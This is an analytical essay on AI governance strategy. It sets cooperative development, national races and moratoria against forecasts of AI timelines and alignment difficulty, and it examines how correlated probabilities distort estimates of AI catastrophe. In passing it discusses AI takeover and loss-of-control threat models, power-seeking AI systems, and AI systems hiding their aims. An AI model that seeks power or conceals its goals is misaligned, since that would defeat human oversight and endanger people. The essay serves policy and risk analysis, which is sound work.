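Under *cooperative development*, no one gets a monopoly on AI. Governments regulate it through national laws and international agreements, and try to keep trustworthy developers ahead of careless ones. The trustworthy developers use their lead to build defences, such as better cybersecurity and protection against engineered diseases, before dangerous AI becomes widely available. Convergence Analysis counts Christiano, Anthropic and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, among its supporters.

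Under *strategic advantage*, the United States or a group of allies takes over its AI companies, formally or in practice, and races to build aligned AI first. It then uses its lead to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate, argues that AGI is so close that nobody can avoid the pressure to race.

Under a *global moratorium*, states agree to slow or stop AI development above some level of capability, and enforce the agreement by controlling advanced chips and large training runs. One proposed moratorium would last 20 years, and another would begin only when AI showed specific dangerous abilities.

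Convergence Analysis measures timelines to "transformative AI", which it defines as AI that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. It grades alignment on a ten-point scale. At levels 1 to 3, today's training methods are enough. At levels 4 to 7, alignment takes methods that are still experimental, such as scalable oversight. At levels 8 to 10, it takes a fundamentally new approach or is impossible. In outline, these are the plans it prefers:

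| Alignment | About 3 years away | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Possibly a moratorium | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Possibly a moratorium | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Strict cooperative development, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially within 10 years | Cooperative development |

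Cooperative development works best on long timelines because regulators need time to learn the job, states need time to build trust, and societies need time to adopt the new defences. It also has the fewest built-in dangers, since it neither puts one government in charge of the most powerful AI nor gives up the benefits of building it. On timelines longer than 20 years, Convergence Analysis prefers it even if alignment is very hard, because researchers may find a safer kind of AI in the meantime.

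If transformative AI is less than five years away, those institutions won't be ready, and dangerous capabilities may spread before anyone can defend against them. A single national project can act faster, and its leaders can put as much effort into safety as they choose. But that helps only if the project can solve alignment, so strategic advantage suits the rows where alignment is easy or moderately difficult. In the moderate row, it remains a competitive option even if transformative AI is more than five years away, because ordinary regulation may not make several competing companies careful enough. It is a poor choice if transformative AI is decades away, because it would start an arms race long before the lead is useful.

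If alignment is very hard, any powerful AI system will turn against people, no matter who builds it. Convergence Analysis calls competition to build such systems a "suicide race" and prefers to stop it.

Timelines can change the plan even for someone who is sure that alignment is easy. That person should want regulation if AI is decades away, a national race if it is four years away, and perhaps a moratorium if it is closer still. Convergence Analysis reasons that a society with so little time to adapt would face misuse and war even if AI did exactly what its owners wanted. Convergence Analysis made this comparison in late 2024, using 2027 as its example of an extremely short timeline. Anyone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' current forecasts is now roughly in that extremely short category, whatever they think about alignment.

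The table doesn't show how likely governments are to adopt each plan. Convergence Analysis assumes that all three are possible and that the reader has no initial preference among them, but admits that a moratorium would be the hardest to bring about. Very short timelines make a moratorium more necessary but also less achievable, because treaties take time.

### What else moves when the dates move

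Two more variables affect the choice. One is takeoff speed. The other is the *balance of offence and defence*, meaning how easily people with powerful AI can cause destruction compared with how easily others can prevent it. Convergence Analysis asserts three links between these variables and the table's axes:

- Longer timelines go with slower takeoff, because taking longer to climb from today's level implies a more gradual climb.
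- Harder alignment favours attackers, because people can't build reliable defensive AI and must also defend themselves against misaligned systems.
- Shorter timelines favour attackers, because most defences work only once society has adopted them, whereas one attacker needs only a working tool.

These claims are about how things in the world depend on each other, not about which people hold which views, and Convergence Analysis supports them with arguments rather than data. The link between timelines and takeoff is the weakest, because AI could stall for 15 years and then advance rapidly after a single discovery. Convergence Analysis itself warns that a moratorium could create a hardware overhang, and advanced AI would then arrive late and take off fast once the moratorium was lifted.

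If the links hold, someone who moves their AGI date forward should also expect a faster takeoff and stronger attackers, which the table already reflects. Someone who accepts an early date but rejects the links could reasonably choose a different plan. Kapoor and Narayanan, for instance, think that defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do. Someone who agreed with them but expected transformative AI within five years would have less reason to want a national project.

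Convergence Analysis includes every combination of timelines and alignment difficulty in the table, regardless of how many people believe it, and does not claim that the two are linked.

### The thinly populated regions

Suppose most people expect either early AI that is hard to align or late AI that is easy to align. According to the table, the first group should want a moratorium and the second should want cooperative development. Few people would have reason to support strategic advantage, and the public debate would look like one between stopping AI and regulating it.

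Answers from the February 2026 summit suggest that the mixed combinations are less common but far from rare. Splitting people at the median date and the median risk estimate gives four groups, each of which would hold 25% of people if the two beliefs were unrelated. With a correlation as strong as the summit's, and answers that follow bell curves, the early-and-risky and late-and-safe groups would hold about 29% each, and the two mixed groups about 21% each. Even a correlation of 0.7 would leave nearly 13% in each mixed group. The summit's risk estimates are only a rough stand-in for beliefs about alignment difficulty.

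People who combine short timelines with easy alignment don't all want the same policy. The national project that Aschenbrenner advocates makes sense for someone who thinks that AGI is near and that the project could keep control of it. Prakash Narayanan, who expects self-improving AI within a year and rules out doom, instead relies on competition between many AI systems, which is not one of the three strategies. Convergence Analysis also has no column or cell for leaving companies alone, which Andreessen wants in the manifesto that Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed. The choice within this group may depend mostly on how far people trust a government with the world's most powerful AI, which neither axis measures.

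A person can also keep expecting powerful AI soon but change their plan for governing it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and calls the passage to it inevitable. Someone who believes this has little reason to campaign for a permanent ban, but could support a national lead, as Amodei did in 2024, or slower development, as he did by autumn 2026.

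In 2023 Christiano was in the opposite mixed quarter, with fairly long timelines and a high risk estimate. Convergence Analysis listed him as a supporter of cooperative development, which is also where the table places someone with such timelines unless alignment is very hard. Only his timelines have changed much since, which moves him left on the table, towards a moratorium. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms, which fits that direction but falls short of a general halt.

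### When the losses are unequal

Each cell of the table gives the best plan for someone who is certain about both the date and the difficulty, which almost nobody is. One reader objected that cooperative development is therefore right only if alignment is extremely likely to be easy. The reader argued that a moratorium is better if there is even a modest chance that alignment is hard, because misalignment would be so much worse than a delay.

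Some invented costs make the argument precise. Suppose that a moratorium costs 10, in lost medicine, growth and so on, and removes the danger completely. Going ahead costs nothing if alignment is easy and 100 if it is hard. The moratorium is the better choice when

chance that alignment is hard × 100 > 10

so the threshold is 10%. A person can think that alignment is probably easy, with 85% confidence, and should still want the moratorium. This person's best guess would put them in the top row of the table, and the plan in the top row would be wrong for them.

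If we treat risk estimates as the chance that alignment is hard, the median summit respondent, at 25%, is well above the threshold, while the median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, at 0.12%, is far below it. That sceptic would want a moratorium only if misalignment were more than 800 times as bad as a halt, which isn't an absurd ratio if misalignment means extinction and the halt lasts a few years. So two people with the same probabilities can disagree about a moratorium because they differ on how bad each outcome would be.

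Convergence Analysis partly accepted the objection, agreeing that a moratorium would look better in a model that covered the full range of timelines and alignment difficulties, especially if the model gave substantial weight to short timelines or hard alignment. But it replied that a moratorium can fail if careful developers stop while others secretly continue. The careful developers would then lose their lead and their chance to build defences, and someone else may still build a misaligned system. If alignment is feasible, a partly successful moratorium could be the worst outcome.

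To include this reply, let *f* be the chance that the moratorium fails and *k* the factor by which failure multiplies the original risk. Trying is worth it when

10 + *f* × *k* × risk × 100 < risk × 100

If half of all attempts fail but failure leaves the risk unchanged (*k* = 1), the threshold doubles to 20%. If failure makes the risk one and a half times as large, the threshold is 40%. If failure doubles the risk, there is no threshold, because the attempt makes catastrophe just as likely as going ahead would, and higher stakes can't justify it. People who agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about a moratorium probably disagree mainly about how likely an attempt is to fail and how much failure would add to the risk, which depends on international coordination and enforcement.

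The readers' argument about enforcement shows how much estimates of *f* can differ. One commenter thought that stopping large training runs would gain a year or two at best, because better algorithms would eventually let personal computers run dangerous AI, and no government could police every laptop. Another thought that controlling chips would be a harder version of the problem of controlling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine. This commenter argued that it should take many years to get from a superintelligence that needs a multibillion-dollar project to one that runs on a few consumer chips. A 20-year halt might therefore be enforceable even if a permanent one is not.

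A moratorium could also succeed too well. The reader who raised the original objection made an exception for a halt that was reasonably likely to prevent friendly AI forever. If there is a 20% chance of this, and losing friendly AI is as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, the halt's expected cost rises from 10 to 28:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28

The threshold is then 28%, slightly above the median estimate at the summit. Many people would deny that a future without superintelligence is as bad as extinction, and for them the threshold would be lower.

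The same reader criticised strategic advantage for needing too much to go right. Its supporters must be confident that alignment is manageable, that their side will win, that the world is better off if it does, and that an AI which merely obeys its makers will bring about a good future. Convergence Analysis replied that American control needn't be ideal, because the important comparison is between one accountable project and a world where anyone malicious can get hold of powerful AI. Fear of misuse can therefore lead people to favour a national project even if they have little faith in the nation.

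### MIRI's four trajectories

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, divide the future differently, into four trajectories. They start from the belief that the present course will probably end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They judge each trajectory by its risk of loss of control of AI, misuse by malicious people, war between great powers, and lasting authoritarian rule.

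In the **light-touch** trajectory, governments mostly leave companies alone. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper treats this as close to the situation in April 2026. Supporters argue that nobody can control a technology this widespread, so letting many people build defences is better than trusting a few with the power. MIRI grants that this trajectory may carry a slightly lower risk of war and authoritarian rule than a national project. But it thinks that biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against, and that nothing in this trajectory addresses loss of control.

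MIRI describes the defensive part of the plan as developing advanced military weapons. Buterin, who favours "defensive acceleration", envisions a more resilient world with privately developed protection against cyberattacks and disease. Convergence Analysis classifies the same idea as cooperative development, its default plan. MIRI and Convergence Analysis therefore disagree partly about labels and partly about whether regulators would be involved.

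**US National Project.** The American government takes some control of AI development, stops secrets from leaving the country and tries to reach superintelligence before anyone else. Its supporters argue that rivals can't be expected to keep an agreement, so either the US or China will lead, and that a large American lead would give the project time to make its systems safe. MIRI considers the project extremely likely to end in loss of control, and expects other powers to threaten war or sabotage. It adds that victory wouldn't last, because the winning government would sooner or later lose power to its AI.

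**Threat of Sabotage.** States deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so a state that sought dominance would provoke its rivals into stopping it. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position. States could still compete economically while keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

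This plan appeals to people who think that the danger is real but that rivals will never trust one another. But it requires each side to see what the other is doing and to act before a project becomes dangerous. Katzke and Futerman treated a rival's readiness to attack data centres as a reason to expect war, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors see it as a reason to expect restraint. MIRI leans towards the more pessimistic view, and points out that even if states stopped trying to dominate one another, they might still build dangerously capable AI for economic reasons.

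Under **Off Switch and Halt**, states first build the ability to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, and then probably use it. Aguirre (2025) argues for this approach in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and build powerful AI tools instead, so a halt needn't mean giving up on AI. MIRI would likewise allow narrow systems for biology and medicine during a long moratorium. It would track advanced chips, restrict the publication of algorithms that make superintelligence much cheaper to build, and steer key researchers towards safer work.

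MIRI's ranking depends heavily on its view that loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence with current methods. A reader who puts that risk at 1% can accept almost everything else in the analysis and still reject the conclusion. For this reader, the main objections to a national project are war and authoritarian rule, and the main objection to a light-touch approach is misuse. None of these dangers obviously justifies a worldwide halt.

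The off switch by itself should appeal to more people than the halt, and MIRI presents it as something that people can support before they agree on the danger. We can check this with the earlier costs. Suppose that building the switch costs 1. If alignment turns out to be hard, there is a 60% chance of a clear warning in time to halt, at a cost of 10, and otherwise the catastrophe costs 100. Someone who gives hard alignment a 5% chance faces these expected costs:

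Go ahead without a switch: 0.05 × 100 = 5

Halt now: 10

Build the switch and wait: 1 + 0.05 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100) = 3.3

This person should oppose a halt and support the switch. On these numbers, the switch is the best of the three options for anyone whose estimate is between about 2% and 20%, which includes many people who would never join a campaign against AI. But MIRI stresses that a warning may not come. If the chance of a timely warning is only 20%, the range shrinks to between about 6% and 11%. People who fear concentrated power would also count the possibility that a government abuses the switch against it.

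Building the switch could take years. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit how fast capabilities grow would be one part of such a switch, but only inside the United States. MIRI also warns that it is practical to track chips now because so few companies can make them, and that this will become less practical if the supply chain expands.

### Nine visions, five plans

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Oscar Delaney and three colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes nine visions, which differ in how governments take part, how centralised AI development becomes, and how the major powers deal with one another. In its account, a person's views on certain cruxes help determine which vision they choose, and they then pursue policies that fit that vision. One crux is the pace of AI progress. Another is how far AI will transform relations between states, which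 doesn't quite match any of this debate's four main questions.

They give each vision separate, admittedly subjective ratings for its feasibility and for three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else. Separate ratings are helpful because people fear different things. A plan that lowers the risk of takeover but raises the risk of dictatorship will look good to someone who most fears takeover and bad to someone who most fears dictatorship.

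Several authors also associate each vision with a set of assumptions about the technology. According to *Four visions of Transformative AI success*, people who hope for AI systems that do specifically what humans want usually assume that future AI will resemble today's language models, and they tend to expect slow takeoff, very high computing needs and few large developers. This description is an impression rather than a survey result, but the assumptions do support the plan, since a few large developers are easier to regulate.

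The writer Caleb Parikh, in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, asks what would have to be true for each plan to work.

| Plan | What happens | Timing and takeoff | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | America gains a lead, makes its AI safe and later shares the benefits | Can work with a very fast takeoff, which turns a small lead into a large one | A big lead or easy control; secrets spread slowly |
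| Relinquishment | Developers and governments pause, then resume when safety has caught up | Slow enough to react, fast enough to cause alarm | Control is very hard; safety research can advance without better AI; nobody can easily defect in secret |
| Immunisation | Society builds layers of defence against harmful AI | Fairly long timelines and, above all, gradual takeoff | Defence outpaces attack; AI spreads widely |
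| Standardisation | International inspectors enforce common limits | Time to build institutions; gradual takeoff | States are willing to enforce the rules; no uncooperative state is far ahead |
| Coproduction | Several powers build AI together, as European states built the physics laboratory CERN | Time to form a coalition; progress fast, but not so fast that one member can seize control | A large project can keep its secrets cheaply; no uncooperative state is far ahead |

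Short timelines count against immunisation, standardisation and coproduction, which all depend on things people need time to build. Someone who expects AGI within three years is left mainly with dominance and relinquishment. They will choose between the two based on how hard they think control is and whether they trust rivals to stop. This may be why people with short timelines so often argue about whether to race or halt.

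But short timelines and hard alignment alone don't lead to relinquishment. One of Parikh's conditions is that safety research doesn't depend much on having more capable AI. Someone who hopes, as Christiano does, that AI systems will find a way to control superintelligence might fear that a long halt would stop work on the tools that could do this, and might prefer a slowdown that keeps those tools available. The Convergence Analysis table can't represent this view.

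Doubts about government can also override the other answers. *Foundational beliefs* (2026) bases a strategy on six beliefs, the first being that timelines are probably short. It criticises plans that expect the government to take the lead through regulation or nationalisation, and cites the American defence department's conflict with Anthropic as a reason to doubt that they would work. Someone who shares both beliefs has reason to doubt standardisation, relinquishment and a government-run version of dominance, because all three need a capable state, though Parikh's version of dominance could also begin with a private company.

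Parikh acknowledges that people can combine the plans. For example, a pause might serve as a bridge to international inspections, or a group of allies might run a joint project that dominates everyone else. A reader of his post suggested surveying people who work on AI governance about which plans they prefer. Adding questions about timelines and risk estimates would test the assumption behind these maps by showing how closely people's plans match their forecasts.

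### Policies that survive a change of plan

Since people are unsure which plan is right, it makes sense to look for policies that help under several. Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost every plan. A national project could lose its lead if rivals stole its technology. Cooperative development depends on keeping responsible developers ahead of reckless ones. Even a moratorium would need security, because thieves could take an existing system and continue the work elsewhere.

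The most likely exception is deterrence by sabotage. If a company protects its data centres so well that no rival can disrupt them, the threat of sabotage does less to restrain it. Supporters of deterrence could want to protect models from theft without protecting projects from disruption, but in practice many of the same measures would do both.

Widening America's lead over China is much more controversial. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes it among policies worth adopting despite uncertainty, arguing that a longer lead gives the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Delaney and colleagues think it is less valuable under visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. A country that is falling behind may suspect that an offer to negotiate is meant to keep it behind.

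Both judgements can be right, given different views about coordination. Suppose that widening the lead is worth +5 if no agreement with China is possible and −4 if one is, because widening it would wreck the negotiations. Better security is worth +3 either way. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that an agreement is possible should value the wider lead at 0.5 and security at 3. Widening the lead is the better use of effort only for someone more than about 78% sure that no agreement is possible. Whether a policy is "low-regret" therefore depends on which futures its supporters take seriously.

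Like developer security, verification could help several plans. The Noahpinion recommendations include faster work on technology that lets parties who distrust each other check that they are both keeping an agreement. A moratorium and Parikh's standardisation plan can't work without it, and even a dominant power might need it to check what other countries were doing in their data centres. Work on verification also raises the chance that an agreement is possible, so it could change which plan is best.

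The Centre for Future Generations took a related approach in Europe. *AI preparedness* selects twenty policies that perform well across five scenarios for AI, and groups them under the aims of building capacity for competitiveness, defending digital sovereignty and leading global governance. But a policy that performs well in every scenario may not be desirable under every vision, because a scenario describes what may happen, while a vision also includes what someone wants to happen. Investment in European AI, for example, might strengthen Europe in all five scenarios and still be unwelcome to a person who wants everyone to slow down.

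Parikh doubts that many good policies fit together whatever the plan, and thinks a policy's usefulness often depends on the wider strategy. Convergence Analysis suggests public awareness of AI risk and stronger governance organisations as examples that would support several plans. If few policies would do so, it thinks people may do better to commit to one plan or a small group of compatible ones.

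Someone who isn't ready to commit to a plan can consider which choices are hardest to undo. Convergence Analysis thinks that cooperative development can turn into a moratorium fairly easily, by gradually tightening the rules. A national race would be much harder to leave, because it destroys the trust that any later agreement would need. MIRI similarly thinks that a halt is more likely to end in authoritarian rule if it comes after one country has won a decisive advantage.

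This favours starting with cooperative development, but less strongly for people with short timelines, because the freedom to change plans later is valuable only if there is time to use it. Short timelines also weaken the case for the "exploratory" perspective in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, whose supporters think that people are still too uncertain to act safely and should do more research first. That could be the wisest plan available if transformative AI is 20 years away, but if it is two years away, waiting for better evidence may amount to accepting whatever the leading companies decide to do.

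## What goes wrong when linked questions are treated as independent

The hardest case for most plans is a combination of events, such as AGI arriving soon, alignment proving hard and states failing to agree on a treaty in time. Anyone preparing for that case needs to know how likely all three are to happen together, which can't be worked out from three separate forecasts.

### Two kinds of world

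Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or forgiving. Each of the three events has a probability of 0.8 in a dangerous world and 0.2 in a forgiving one. Within either kind of world, the events are independent.

Each event then has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Someone who treats the three as independent will multiply 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 and get 0.125. The true figure is more than twice as high:

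P(all three) = 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.256 + 0.004 = 0.26

The events are linked because each is evidence about the kind of world. If AGI arrives soon, the chance that the world is dangerous rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the chance of hard alignment rises too:

P(hard alignment, given AGI soon) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Both events are caused by the kind of world we are in, and neither causes the other. A law that delayed AGI would therefore leave alignment as hard as before.

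A person who knows only the separate probabilities can't work out the probability that all the events happen, but can put limits on it. It can't be higher than the smallest separate probability, and it can't be lower than zero or the sum of the separate probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of events. In this example the limits are 0, if the three events never all happen together, and 0.5, if they always happen or fail together. Knowing that each pair occurs together with probability 0.34 narrows the range to between 0.18 and 0.34.

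### Multiplying the wrong probabilities

Multiplying probabilities works if each one is conditional on the earlier events. Given that AGI arrives soon and alignment proves hard, the chance of no treaty is about 0.765, so the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.68 × 0.765, or 0.26. Multiplying unconditional probabilities instead gives too low a figure, and the relative error grows with the number of events. For ten events like these, the result is 0.1% when the true figure is 5.4%.

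In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid this mistake. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% |
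| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5.1%** |

Carlsmith writes that the probability of the trillion-dollar failure "goes up a lot" once he supposes that people badly want such systems and that safe ones are much harder to build. But he warns that it is hard to imagine fully what one would believe if the earlier steps were true, so a forecaster may still underestimate how connected the steps are. He adds that the total may depend on the number of steps, and that catastrophe could come by a route not on the list.

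To check for such effects, Carlsmith redid the estimate with three steps, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%, the same as for the longer argument. Strictly, it should have been at least the longer argument's 5.1%, because the shorter one doesn't require strong incentives and so covers more ways for things to go wrong. The discrepancy is tiny compared with his other uncertainties. His low and high estimates for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

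Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the misuse of such chains the *multiple-stage fallacy*. People don't revise their beliefs enough after each stage, they forget about other routes to the outcome, and they prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make almost anything look unlikely. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, finds all three faults in an estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6%:

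0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

The two 0.3s are the chance that ordinary training fails to align AI and the chance that more sophisticated methods then fail too. The blogger had already specified that each number assumes the earlier failures. Still, the failure of ordinary training would suggest that alignment was hard, so it seems odd to give the more sophisticated methods the same 70% chance of success. Doubling their chance of failure to 60% would double the total to 5.2%.

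Bentham's Bulldog also points out that people make the opposite mistake of believing a long argument without multiplying the chances that each part is right. Splitting a question into stages can also raise an estimate. Harms gives the example of someone who assigns a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for any one year, and ends up with a 63% chance of doom.

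### How shuffled answers lowered an estimate

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates used Carlsmith's approach to argue that people concerned about AI overestimate the risk. Bates surveyed 42 readers of forums where AI risk is a common topic. They estimated the probability of each of six steps from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe caused by AI that nobody controls. The average answers multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the probability of the catastrophe, they averaged 23.2%.

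Bates then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each step he picked one respondent's answer at random, so a single forecast might combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a rogue AI. More than half of these forecasts were below 3%, and their average was 1.6%. One very low answer makes the product very low, and no high answer can make up for it, since even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

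But picking each answer separately discards any connection between one person's answers. Suppose one respondent is sure the world is dangerous and answers 0.8 to all three questions in the earlier example, while another is sure it is forgiving and answers 0.2. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 51.2% and 0.8%, which average 26%. Picking each answer at random from the two respondents before multiplying gives an average of 12.5%, which repeats the mistake in the earlier example.

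A commenter in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* made the objection with a more extreme pair. Aida gives each of the six steps a 10% chance and Bjorn gives each 99%, so Aida's probability of catastrophe is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%. The simple average of their views is 47%, but shuffling their answers would reduce it to 2.6%.

Bates called this the strongest argument against his method, which he had already described in the essay as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He argued that the connections in his data were mostly confined to the question about alignment. As a simple test, another commenter suggested multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the shuffled ones.

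| | Answers shuffled | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the columns aren't perfectly comparable. Shuffling cut the simple average by almost half. Bates thought an error of that size was tolerable when people's estimates differ by factors of ten.

The headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, and that choice of average affected it much more than the shuffling did. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the appropriate root and converts the result back to a probability. It gives great weight to very small probabilities, and Bates defends it because it doesn't treat one in a million as roughly one in a hundred. But it can badly mislead someone who must act without knowing which forecast is right. In the two-world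 example, the geometric mean of odds for 51.2% and 0.8% is 8.4%, yet the catastrophe would happen in 26% of such cases. The headline figure also depends on a few very low answers, since removing the lowest tenth raised it to about 7%.

The same respondents tend to give high answers to several questions, which doesn't show that the events themselves are linked. But someone with no view of their own, who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, should treat the respondents as 42 possible worlds. The events are then linked in that person's forecast, and 17.3% is the figure to use.

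Bates won a prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which awarded $225,000 in total. One of the organisers said afterwards that the winning entries, which were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, had not collectively changed the judges' views much.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made a bolder claim about timelines in a less successful entry in the same contest, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

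They divided the question into ten steps. Five concern technology: suitable algorithms (60%), AI that learns faster than people (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap, capable robots (60%), and a huge increase in chip and power production (46%). The other five are the chances that progress survives regulation (70%), delays caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and economic depression (95%). The ten numbers do multiply to 0.4%.

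Commenters immediately objected that the steps were related. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AI progress, running costs and manufacturing were "massively correlated", but said they had allowed for this. For instance, they gave chips and power 46% on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Without that assumption, the estimate would have been much lower.

They hadn't always managed this. Their estimate for war relied heavily on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. One critic pointed out that if the world had massively expanded chip production, as an earlier step supposes, Taiwan would probably matter less. The two conceded that they might have been thinking too much of today's distribution of factories. But even if correcting this raised the chance of surviving war from 70% to 90%, the total would rise only from 0.4% to 0.5%.

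Dependence alone can't justify a high estimate either. Even if all ten numbers were unconditional probabilities and the events were as tightly linked as possible, the joint probability couldn't exceed the smallest number, 16%. Anyone who thinks transformative AGI by 2043 is more likely than that has to dispute the numbers or the list of steps.

The more damaging criticisms did dispute the list. It includes wars and depressions that could delay AI but no surprises that could put it back on schedule, such as an international race or an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. The critic who pointed this out added three such events at 5% each, any one of which would be enough, and the overall probability rose from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each it would still be about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that including these possibilities was reasonable and gave much higher numbers.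 The critic admitted a weakness in the calculation, which is that it is harder to speed up a world decades behind schedule than to slow down one barely on schedule.

Another commenter objected that success on one step can make up for failure on another. For example, very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for cheap chips. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random amounts is above average by requiring each amount to be above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2.

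One defender of the method noted that Yudkowsky had based his case for the fallacy on only two examples, and that businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many website visitors will buy something. But those businesses can check their estimates against thousands of visitors, which nobody can do for AGI.

Developments since 2023 also affect several steps. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, better algorithms, faster learning and lower running costs would all become more likely. A forecaster who raised only one of the ten probabilities in response would miss most of the effect.

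### Counting one opinion several times

Suppose an analyst says that AGI is near, that alignment is hard and that there will be no treaty in time. These claims should not be counted as three pieces of evidence that the world is dangerous unless three separate discoveries established them. In that case, since each event is four times as likely in a dangerous world, together they would favour a dangerous world by 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%.

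But the analyst may have first decided which kind of world this is and then based all three answers on that judgment. If that judgment is right 80% of the time, the first answer raises the probability of a dangerous world to 80%, and the other two don't change it.

Agreement between experts can mislead in the same way. If n equally accurate experts make errors that have a correlation of r with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent experts:

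n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Twenty experts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.9 independent experts, or 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5). Adding more experts hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. If the correlation were 0.1, the same 20 experts would be worth about seven independent ones.

The r in this formula describes people's *errors*, which nobody can measure for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Experts may agree because they are all correct. The best clue to whether they share errors is how they came to agree. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are largely people who already worry about it. Bates searched for published models of the risk and found eleven, but ten of these were reviews of Carlsmith's that put new numbers into his six steps. If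 Carlsmith overlooked a route to catastrophe, or a way to avoid one, all eleven estimates would share the omission.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Planners often test a plan by changing one assumption at a time. Suppose a plan can cope with any two of the three bad events but fails if all three happen. If a planner starts with a world where none of them happens and introduces each one separately, the plan passes every test. Yet it fails with probability 0.26, which is slightly more than the combined probability of the three cases with exactly one bad event (0.24).

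The same problem affects estimates. If someone raises Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems to 80%, the risk doubles to about 10%. But if the reason is new evidence that AI systems are good at hiding their aims, expensive failures should also be more likely and harder to contain. If those two probabilities rise to 80% and 60%, the risk is 19%.

Researchers sometimes test assumptions separately because there are too many combinations to test. Corin Katzke's guide to scenario planning for Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well EU competition law would work as AI develops. Their variables, which include the speed of development and the number of developers, allow 486 combinations, so they mostly examined the variables one by one. Katzke worries that this misses effects that appear only in combination. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years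 to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard, but want AGI sooner if alignment is easy.

### Plans that fail together

Funders can make the same mistake when they divide their money. Suppose one plan works only if AGI comes late, another only if alignment is easy, and a third only if states agree on a treaty. Each has an 80% chance of working in a forgiving world and a 20% chance in a dangerous one, and the two worlds are equally likely, so each plan has a 50% chance overall. If the plans were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 87.5%. Because they tend to succeed or fail together, it is only 74%. That chance is 99% in the forgiving world, where backup plans are least needed, and 49% in the dangerous one.

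Parikh's immunisation, standardisation and coproduction plans share this weakness, because all three need time.

Safeguards can also fail together. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) discusses models of AI risk in which humanity has several layers of protection and catastrophe happens only if every layer fails. Someone with no idea whether each layer will hold might give each an even chance and multiply the probabilities. Grossi argues that, because the layers are related, the probability of doom is higher than this calculation suggests.

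### Treating beliefs as a package

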